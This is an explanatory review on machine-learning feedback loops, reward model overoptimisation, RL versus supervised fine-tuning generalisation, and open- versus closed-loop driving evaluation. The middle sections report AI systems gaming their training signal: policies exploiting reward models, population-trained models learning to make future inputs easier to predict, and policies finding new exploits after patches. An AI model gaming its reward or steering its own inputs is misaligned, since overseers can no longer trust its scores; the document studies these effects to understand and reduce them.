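Recommender systems have a similar loop, because they train on choices that their earlier recommendations influenced. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated an online shop using Amazon purchase data and periodically retrained its recommender. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, but customers as a group bought a narrower one, and demand concentrated on a few popular items. Both can happen if, for instance, people who each read one genre all start buying the same five bestsellers.

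*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports the opposite for individuals. In its simulations, when users followed recommendations at a fixed rate, the diversity of each person's choices fell over time with every recommender and dataset. Both studies start from real data but simulate how people respond, so their disagreement is a reason not to treat either result as a measurement of a real platform. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, real loops are hard to study because access to companies' data is limited, observation periods are short and results are hard to reproduce.

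Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, cite an earlier finding that a model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Doctors had already been treating these patients more aggressively, which lowered the risk recorded in the hospital data. No hospital is reported to have acted on the prediction, but using it to justify giving these patients less care would complete a feedback loop by removing the reason the prediction was right.

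### Can a classifier learn to change its inputs?

A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a training method can act on. Ordinary training fits a classifier to each batch of examples and doesn't reward it for making the next batch easier. The incentive to influence users may still exist, but it is *hidden*, meaning that the training method doesn't act on it.

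One experiment tested whether a model would learn to make its future targets easier to predict. The model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both averaging zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected squared error at the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes all uncertainty about the next value of the first number. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this.

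Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The loss function stayed the same, but large populations often learned to make the dishonest prediction. Copies that had made their own future easier had lower losses at selection, so they survived. A company could create a similar outer loop by running several recommenders for a month and keeping the one with the most clicks.

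RL agents usually have this incentive by design, since they earn more reward by reaching better states. Setting the discount factor to zero should remove it, because the agent then values only its immediate reward. In a second test, cooperating lowered an agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its reward at the next step by 1, so an agent with a discount factor of zero should not cooperate. A simple policy-gradient agent behaved as expected, but Q-learning agents in three of five runs kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. They tended to repeat their previous action, so they were often cooperating when they received the reward for having cooperated one step earlier, and this raised their estimate of cooperation's value.

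One remedy is to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefits a different learner. This largely worked in the two small tests, but not in a simulated news service. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The simulation shows that a training method can amplify such effects, but it isn't evidence that real news services have them, because Krueger and colleagues built these changes into it.

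### When a policy optimises against a learned reward

The usual method for training chatbots on human preferences combines supervised learning and RL. People compare pairs of answers, and supervised learning trains a *reward model* to predict which one they prefer. RL then trains the chatbot's policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those in the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the equivalent of *covariate shift*, in which a model encounters a different mix of inputs from the one it trained on.

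*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This may do little harm while apologies are rare and appropriate. But training a policy on those scores encourages it to apologise more, and the reward model then scores answers unlike any that people compared. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when the score keeps rising but the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

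Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised answers against each proxy, using either RL or *best-of-n* sampling, and checked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

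Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed from the original policy's. The gold scores followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. The best-of-n gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted scores accurately up to n = 60,000.

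Noise in the reward model cannot fully explain the decline. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then the true quality still rises, but only half as fast as the score. The inflated score resembles the overestimated values in Q-learning. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from using the reward model on answers outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

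Overoptimisation can occur without RL, since it also occurs with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also finds it in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But it does not appear in every run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model using a deliberately biased scoring system. In most settings the biased score kept rising while an unbiased score fell or levelled off, but in two settings this did not happen. The suggested reason is that the policy rarely produced the behaviour that the biased score favoured, so it had little chance to discover the reward.

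### More comparisons, or better ones?

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but they found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

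$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

More comparisons raise the ceiling on a policy's improvement slowly, because the policy can only benefit from choosing among answers the comparisons provide information about, and the best of m random draws from a normal distribution improves only as √(log m). In this idealised form, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%. The formula also implies that K should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

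Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It fitted the peak scores well, but for the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted about equally well. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not test the formula with RL training or human judgements.

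Choosing more relevant comparisons may therefore help more than collecting many of the same kind. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons, if they all compare the original policy's answers. Its method gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers resemble what the current policy produces, then retrains the reward model. Without new comparisons, this produced a higher final reward than standard training. Like the policing correction, it adjusts for how the data was collected, but it cannot recover information about kinds of answer that nobody compared.

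The more direct approach is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if the coefficients stayed constant, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, would raise the final gold score by β_RL·d·log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a gold model instead of people. Overoptimisation decreased, but the improvements started to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained.

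*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried to target the reward model's known faults. It turned answers in which a policy had exploited the model into about 15,000 new pairs and added them to the original 30,000. A policy trained against the new reward model still exploited it, mostly in different ways. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it on known attacks, but new adversaries still beat it.

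### What still differs

Feedback loops run at different speeds. A steering policy's actions affect its next inputs within a fraction of a second, so its errors can compound within one episode. A bank may use the same credit model for months, which gives it time to compare forecasts with repayments before retraining. A reward model can be used for a whole training run while the policy's outputs move away from the data the reward model was trained on. During the run, people may see only the reward model's score, which may no longer be reliable.

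In RL, influencing future inputs is normally part of the task, and an agent that reaches easier states gets more reward. A classifier usually changes its future inputs as a side effect, unless an outer selection process rewards it for doing so. But a harmful loop can form without that incentive, as with the policing model, which only counts crimes but ends up sending every patrol to one district.

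Retraining helps when the new data can reveal the model's errors. The shop sees its actual sales whatever it forecast, so retraining corrects the forecast as long as sales do not react too strongly to it. New comparisons of a policy's latest answers can also expose faults in a reward model. The police discover no crime in the district they do not visit, so a longer record only strengthens the original error. In the urn model, choosing the district at random each day would reveal the true crime rates.

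## Which generalises better when the same task is learned both ways?

A direct comparison trains two copies of one network on the same task, one from labels and one from reward, and tests both in the same new conditions. The early experiments on overfitting in RL did not do this. The CoinRun agents solved far fewer new levels than training levels, but the experiment included no behaviour-cloned agent for comparison.

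### Finding the way through a building

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compares the two methods on simulated robots that navigate indoors. Each robot receives its camera view and the goal's position relative to itself, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

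Song trained both agents from scratch in four buildings, with 2,000 start-goal pairs in each. Both agents used the same recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations. One learned by behaviour cloning from shortest paths calculated by a planner. The other learned by RL, using PPO, with a reward for every step that shortened the remaining path and a bonus for arriving.

Song measured how often each agent arrived and how direct its route was. The second measure is called SPL (success weighted by path length):

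$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)},$$

where S_i is 1 if the agent reached goal i and 0 if it did not, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path and p_i the length of the path it took. A robot that walks 12.5 metres when 10 would do scores 0.8.

On the training pairs, the cloned agent scored about 96% on both success rate and SPL, and beat PPO's SPL by 13 points. On new pairs in the same buildings, PPO reached the goal 96.75% of the time and beat the cloned agent on both measures. PPO also did better in 14 buildings that neither agent had seen. When Song doubled the demonstrations to 4,000 per building, the cloned agent nearly matched PPO's SPL but still reached the goal clearly less often.

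Song attributes PPO's advantage to learning from failed attempts. An agent that sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall has still learned how to reach the hall, and it can later join that route to another. Song expects the advantage to persist even with an infinite number of perfect demonstrations. The explanation is a hypothesis, since no experiment removed the failed attempts to see whether the advantage disappeared. It is also unclear how PPO would join the routes. In Song's formulation, PPO scores each action by the rewards that followed it in the same episode, but joining routes from different episodes would need something like the bootstrapped targets of Q-learning.

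Compounding error would explain the results at least as well. The cloned agent's SPL equalled its success rate, so whenever it arrived, it had taken the shortest path. It never strayed and then recovered, as we should expect of a policy trained only on shortest paths. The PPO agent had trained in the states its own mistakes led to, and after each step it received a reward, calculated from the building's map, that reflected whether it was getting closer. DAgger, which asks the expert for corrections in the states that the learner reaches, would have given the cloned agent similar practice. Song did not include it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reward from the effect of the data.

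The agents also had few buildings to learn from. Training in four buildings instead of one improved both agents' performance in unseen buildings, but it lowered their scores on new routes in the training buildings, especially the cloned agent's.

Not every kind of RL has this advantage. The offline agent on the Hopper robot, for instance, failed at a task it could have learned by copying the expert. Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. For these models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues among the evidence that RL generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

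### Training on answers that a program can check

Most of the recent comparisons use language models. Researchers take two copies of the same pretrained model and train one further with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised learning, on tasks such as mathematics problems.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on written solutions, often from a larger model called the *teacher*. It is behaviour cloning with log loss, in which each token counts as an action.

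In *RL with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks the final answers. A common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples G solutions to each problem, gives each a reward r_i, and calculates an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

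### What happened on new tasks

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave this debate its slogan. One of its tasks is GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, with variants of the game as out-of-distribution tests. In a version where the model sees pictures of the cards, more RL improved both its reading of the cards and its overall success, while more SFT made both worse. However, the RL runs started from a model that had already had some SFT, so the experiment compares more SFT with a switch to RL. Every run that applied RL directly to the base model, Llama 3.2, failed because the model followed instructions too poorly to earn useful rewards.

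Other researchers train models on one subject or task and test them on others. Huan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that those trained by RL also improved on other reasoning and non-reasoning tasks, while those trained by SFT often got worse on non-reasoning tasks. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), models were trained on a single task. On average, SFT raised accuracy on that task by 4.0% and lowered it on the others by 5.1%, while RL raised it by 6.8% on the training task and by 2.3% on the others.

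*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) compares what small models learn from SFT and RL when trained to translate languages with few written resources, including varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. SFT trained the model to reproduce the reference translation. RL rewarded it for a high chrF score, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows average chrF scores for Qwen3-4B.

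| Test | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romansh varieties in the training data | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Romansh varieties held out of training | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Five unrelated languages | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| The same five, with no reference material in the prompt | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

SFT did better on Romansh, including the held-out varieties, and RL did better on unrelated languages such as Wolof and Guarani. The last row shows that the RL-trained model had no useful knowledge of those languages in its weights. It had become better at using a dictionary and example sentences. The SFT-trained model scored lower on the unrelated languages with the reference material than without it, so it had lost some of the ability to use such material. (A Llama model trained by SFT scored about the same either way.)

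The RL-trained model also wrote out its reasoning step by step before translating, as instructed in the prompt, while the SFT targets contained only the finished translation. Some of the gap may therefore come from SFT teaching the model to skip the reasoning.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. This is hard even for strong models. A false hint in a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine trials out of ten, but the model predicted that the hint would make no difference. RL improved such predictions in all three open models tested, and training on one type of question often helped with other types, though unevenly. After SFT on the same data, performance collapsed on question types the training had not covered, and adding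 RL afterwards did not repair the loss. SFT therefore looks like a poor first stage for this task, although the card-game experiments needed it.

Several results go against the slogan:

- *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds neither method clearly ahead when vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, move to new subjects. On text-only tests, RL alone did slightly worse than SFT, while SFT followed by RL did as well or better.
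- Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer of SFT with a short training run, but longer training changed the outcome.
- *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes both methods as losing ability outside mathematics, with RL losing less.

Explanations of RL's advantage therefore also have to explain why it sometimes disappears.

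### Does RL win by changing the model less?

One explanation is that RL trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data), which keeps the model close to its starting point and so preserves its other skills.

Suppose a model solves quadratic equations by factoring 60% of the time, by the standard formula 30% of the time and by completing the square 1% of the time, and gets the remaining 9% wrong. The closest perfect policy drops the wrong answers and scales up the rest in proportion, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of −ln(0.91), or about 0.09. If the model instead learned to copy a teacher who always completes the square, it would also be perfect, but the divergence would be −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. RL tends towards the smaller change because it can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces, although it isn't guaranteed to reach the closest policy.

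*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT ends up using only the strategies that appeared in the demonstrations. How much SFT damages a model therefore depends on the teacher that wrote the demonstrations. Demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, which presumably already solved problems more like the teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the Qwen3 model trained by SFT even beat the models trained by RL.

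If closeness fully explained the difference, SFT on answers that resemble the model's own should generalise as well as RL. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained one copy by RL on mathematics, which raised its average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. They then trained other copies by SFT on one correct solution per problem. The solutions came either from the RL-trained copy, and so resembled what the base model might write, or from a larger teacher, Qwen3-14B.

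Training on either kind of solution brought mathematics scores to about the level RL reached. On the other tests, the copy's solutions worked better than the teacher's, as the closeness explanation predicts, but both resulting models still scored below the RL-trained one. A mixture of 70% copy solutions and 30% teacher solutions did better than either source alone, which closeness by itself would not predict.

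Lu and colleagues also trained vision-language models on correct solutions that the models had written themselves. Across six tests of visual and mathematical reasoning, the larger model averaged 53.2% after this training, 53.9% after SFT on a teacher's solutions and 53.1% after RL. Training on its own solutions gave the model no advantage on these tests, but most of them resemble the training problems, so they are weak evidence about distant transfer.

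### Does RL win by skipping the hardest examples?

In GRPO, if all eight answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the question contributes almost nothing to training. SFT trains on every example, including those far beyond the model's ability.

Lu and colleagues suspected that this filter explains RL's advantage. They trained vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to name objects in photographs, and separately to locate objects from a description. They sampled eight answers to each training example and classed the example as easy if all eight were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise.

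They then applied SFT to equal numbers of examples from each group. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on hard photographs raised its accuracy on new photographs of the same kind by 7.1 points, but lowered it by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the objects. Training on medium-difficulty photographs raised accuracy by 7.3 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R.

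Leaving out the hard examples was enough for SFT to overtake RL. The table shows average accuracy over the four out-of-distribution tests, in percent.

| Training | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None after the initial stage | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT on all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| RL (GRPO) on all examples | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

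(Lu and colleagues give the last figure as 62.1, but their four scores average 61.1.)

RL improved on the starting model (first row) by less than a point, so most of its lead over ordinary SFT comes from the damage that SFT did. Hard examples caused that damage, though they made up only 13.5% of the training set. A 5% share was enough to lower accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.7 points. Hard examples also produced larger updates to the network throughout training. Lu and colleagues suggest that these updates encourage the network to fit noisy or ambiguous patterns. If the model never produces a photograph's label in eight attempts, the label may simply be debatable.

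This is good evidence for the tasks of naming and locating objects, where answers are short and the label leaves no choice of method. Lu and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, mostly from one family, and usually updated only a small set of added weights. Hou and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in mathematics. When they removed problems the model had never solved during RL, the SFT dataset shrank to about 10,000 solutions, yet performance on other kinds of reasoning improved. SFT came close to RL only when the dataset had more solutions per problem.

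### What changes inside the network?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference in the models' internal activity. They trained copies of the same base models by SFT and by RL on the same mathematics dataset. The RL-trained copies did better on questions about science and everyday knowledge. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, where the score fell from 77.6% for the base model to 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT.

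Shi and colleagues compared the copies using a *sparse crosscoder*, a separate network that learns to describe the activity of several models with one shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time. A feature belongs to one model if it helps to reconstruct that model's activity but not the others'.

The base model and its trained copies shared most features. SFT quickly added many features of its own, which then stayed largely fixed, and it dropped many of the base model's. RL added far fewer, and the features most distinctive of the RL-trained copy kept changing until late in training.

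Shi and colleagues then searched for features that cause generalisation. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right, and selected the features that were more active in the RL-trained model across all five test subjects. This left 50 features for one pair of models and 16 for the other. Switching these features off made the RL-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Forcing them on made the base models answer 13% to 56% correctly.

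These interventions show that the features affect the answers, but the percentages are hard to interpret. A model that has chosen the wrong option out of four will be right a third of the time if it switches to another at random. The selected questions are also ones the RL-trained model answered correctly, so almost any disturbance can only lower its score. The percentages need to be compared with the effect of intervening on the same number of randomly chosen features.

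Another problem with treating smaller internal changes as the cause of better generalisation is that the SFT-trained copies imitated a teacher's reasoning. Their new features may therefore reflect the teacher's style more than the training method. Training a copy by SFT on many answers from an RL-trained model would separate the effects of style and method. If that copy generalised well but still acquired many new features, the amount of internal change could not explain the difference in generalisation.

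### Eight answers against one

In the comparison by Hou and colleagues described above, both methods used the same problems, which looks fair. But RL sampled eight solutions to each problem, and SFT saw one. Hou and colleagues therefore gave SFT more solutions and changed what they held equal:

1. **Solvable problems.** One correct solution to every problem that the model had solved at least once during RL, about 10,000 in all.
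2. **Correct solutions.** As many correct solutions to each problem as the model had found during RL, about 39,000 in all.
3. **All solutions.** As many solutions to each problem as the model had written during RL, right or wrong, about 138,000 in all.

SFT came close to RL on the tests outside mathematics with 39,000 solutions and matched it with 138,000. Mixing solutions from the different sources at the larger size raised SFT above RL, and the best mixture took 90% from the RL-trained copy and 10% from the larger teacher. A separate test of whether the additional computation was responsible supported the same conclusion.

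About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, and SFT trained the model to imitate them as if they were right. Surprisingly, this helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these solutions contain correct intermediate steps. SFT caught up with RL even while copying mistakes, which also counts against another possible explanation of RL's advantage, that RL can push the model away from mistakes.

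To find out what the larger datasets added, Hou and colleagues had another language model label the method used in each solution. It identified 138 methods, most of them rare. In datasets with more solutions per problem, more of the rare methods appeared at least 100 times, the threshold for counting them. Models trained on those datasets also used rare methods more often on non-mathematical tests, and answered more questions correctly with them. These findings are correlational and depend on a language model's labels, but they fit the idea that variety is what the additional solutions supply.

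There is also a theorem about a very simple transformer, which can be illustrated by the task of finding a railway station. Suppose you can find it by following the river, the church tower or the signposts. In training, all the clues are visible, and nearly every demonstration follows the river. RL rewards any route that reaches the station, so it teaches the model to use every clue, while SFT teaches it to follow the river. In a new town where only the church tower is visible, the SFT-trained model will struggle to find the station.

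In the theorem, each question has K clues, each leading to its own correct answer, and the new test shows only one of them. After RL, the probability of a wrong answer is of order 1/K³, whichever clue remains. After SFT, it is equally small if the answer made up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations. If the answer made up at most 1/K of them, the model is right no more than half the time. With 100 clues, those thresholds are about 22% and 1%. (The result is for large K, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

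The theorem favours RL by assuming it can calculate the exact expected reward over every possible answer. In practice, RL learns from only a handful of samples and cannot reinforce a method that never appears among them. RL can also reduce variety. In the Alice and Bob experiment, it removed one of the model's two characters and all of that character's correct answers.

The experiments show that SFT can generalise as well as RL, but they do not offer a way to avoid RL, because most of the best training data came from a model that had already been through RL on the same problems. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B, SFT with 138,000 solutions from the larger teacher alone averaged 39.7, compared with 42.5 for RL. Solutions from the RL-trained copy gave 42.1, and an equal mixture of the two gave 42.6, which is best read as a tie with RL.

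Closeness, filtering and variety are compatible explanations. In RL, the model trains on several of its own answers to each question and learns almost nothing from questions where every answer fails. SFT usually has none of these properties, because most of its datasets contain one answer per question from a stronger model. Each property seems to help when added to SFT, although Lu and colleagues found no gain from using the model's own answers alone. None of the properties requires a reward during the final training, although finding the right data may require one.

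### What counts as out-of-distribution?

The studies are all presented as tests of generalisation, but the new conditions range from a different route through the same building to a different school subject.

| Study | Training | New conditions | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Routes in four buildings | New routes, then 14 new buildings | RL |
| Chu and colleagues | A card game | Variants of the game | RL |
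| Šnajdr and colleagues | Translation with reference material | Unrelated languages, same form of prompt | RL |
| Zeng, Assis and Wang | Some types of question about the model's own behaviour | Other types of question | RL |
| Lu and colleagues | Naming and locating objects | Artistic images, unusual photographs, other descriptions | SFT without hard examples |
| Shi and colleagues | Mathematics | Science and everyday knowledge | RL |
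| Hou and colleagues | Mathematics | Twelve tests, including planning, science and other languages | About equal with matched data |

By the stricter definition used earlier, Song's new routes are fresh samples from the training conditions. The new buildings are too if we treat all the buildings in the collection as one distribution, although four is a very small sample.

When researchers train a model on mathematics and test it on science, the science is new only relative to the last stage of training. The pretraining data already included science, so these tests largely measure whether the model retained what it learned earlier. This doesn't apply to a classifier or game-playing agent trained from random weights, because it has no earlier learning to retain.

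The tests may also measure whether a model still answers in the expected format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, Hou and colleagues' base model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on one teacher solution per problem 1.1%. Random guessing would score around 10%, so 1.1% probably means that the scoring program could seldom find an answer in the output, perhaps because the model used the wrong format or ran out of space. The base model may have had a milder version of the same problem.

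This affects the averages considerably. RL's gain over the base model averages 10 points across twelve tests, and about 8 of those points come from three of them (MMLU-Pro, a set of varied reasoning puzzles and a planning test). Losing the ability to answer in a usable form is a real failure, but a few formatted examples could repair it, whereas they would not restore lost scientific knowledge.

### Why these results fit the error bounds

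The theorems on compounding error bound how badly a *cloned* policy can do, so good results for RL do not contradict them. If anything, they give a reason to expect RL to do well, because RL trains a model on text it wrote itself. SFT trains the model to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

The cases where SFT catches up also fit the theory. Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning with log loss avoids the quadratic growth in error when the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent it exactly. The RL-trained copy has the same architecture as the model that learns from it, so an exact match is possible, but a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to match a teacher twice its size. However, both experts sample their answers, so neither is deterministic, and with a random expert the worst-case loss shrinks only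 with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Eight times as many solutions would then reduce the bound by a factor of about 2.8. The analogy is loose because the theorems apply to new questions of the same kind and do not cover moving from mathematics to science.

The experiments that made RL look fragile do not contradict these results either, because they compared a single agent's performance on training levels and new ones. An agent can lose a third of its score on new levels and still outscore a cloned agent there. Song's PPO agent had a lower SPL than the cloned agent on the routes both had trained on, but a higher SPL everywhere else.

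## Do these failures appear in driving systems and language-model agents?

Researchers can test the same driving network both open-loop, by comparing its output with what human drivers did on recorded trips, and closed-loop, by letting it drive, usually in a simulator. If its errors compound, the network can do well on the open-loop test and badly on the closed-loop test.

### Two scores for one network

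In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 steering networks by behaviour cloning in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks differed in data, architecture and training procedure. Each then had to steer to destinations in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. Among the half with the lowest squared steering error on recorded drives, the absolute correlation between that error and the success rate was only 0.39.

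Two of the networks had similar average errors on recordings, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The first typically crashed because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and such a brief mistake hardly affects an average over hours of driving. The average also doesn't show whether errors cancel out. A car that always points 1° to the left of the lane's direction is 2.6 metres off course after 150 metres, while one that alternates between 1° left and 1° right stays near the middle, even though its errors are just as large.

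The error became much more informative when Codevilla and colleagues changed the recordings. Recordings with noise in the expert's steering raised the correlation to 0.54, and views from cameras facing 30 degrees to either side raised it to 0.77. Those views resemble what a car sees after it has turned off course. Because only the recordings changed, this is good evidence that ordinary recordings test networks on the wrong states. The T²ε bound allows for this gap.

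Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two scores can move in opposite directions. They used nuPlan, which builds 15-second simulations from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the car under test. All scores range from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
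|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and short simulations) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned corrections) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open ignores other traffic and uses only its own recent motion and the centre line of its route, yet it predicted the human driver's path better than any other planner. IDM, a rule-based method more than twenty years old, predicted that path badly but drove much better than PDM-Open.

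PDM-Hybrid helps explain the mismatch. It uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and adds learned corrections only after that. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the corrections doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. Much of an open-loop score can therefore come from predictions that don't affect the car's driving.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the reacting traffic also follows IDM's rules, which may favour IDM. But IDM also beat PDM-Open by 26 points in replayed traffic, so this cannot be the main reason for its lead. The closed-loop score also has flaws, since the recorded human drive loses 20 points in reacting traffic, presumably because the other cars no longer behave as they did when the human was driving.

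### Better measures and other causes

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a newer driving network, on longer routes with more complex traffic. They measured closed-loop performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Two error measures had correlated at about 0.65 with success in the older study. In this one, they correlated at 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score.

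Aich and colleagues did better by giving more weight to errors on frames where the network was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they switched off random units several times and checked how much the prediction changed. The weighted error correlated at 0.69 with the driving score, or 0.80 when they measured uncertainty by the disagreement between separate networks instead. These figures depend partly on the choice of networks, some of which they had deliberately impaired to widen the range of performance. The weighted error also did well in trials with small physical vehicles, though on longer outdoor routes a plain average of the action errors correlated more closely with the driving score.

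Another approach is to score a predicted path by what would happen if the car followed it. NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded traffic, calculates

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12},$$

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route.

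In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight driving systems. The rank correlation between one open-loop score and closed-loop driving was 0.90. For distance from the human driver's path, they report a correlation of −0.36 over seven systems, but the correlation calculated from the seven pairs they list is −0.14. Both of these distance correlations are too weak to be useful for choosing a system.

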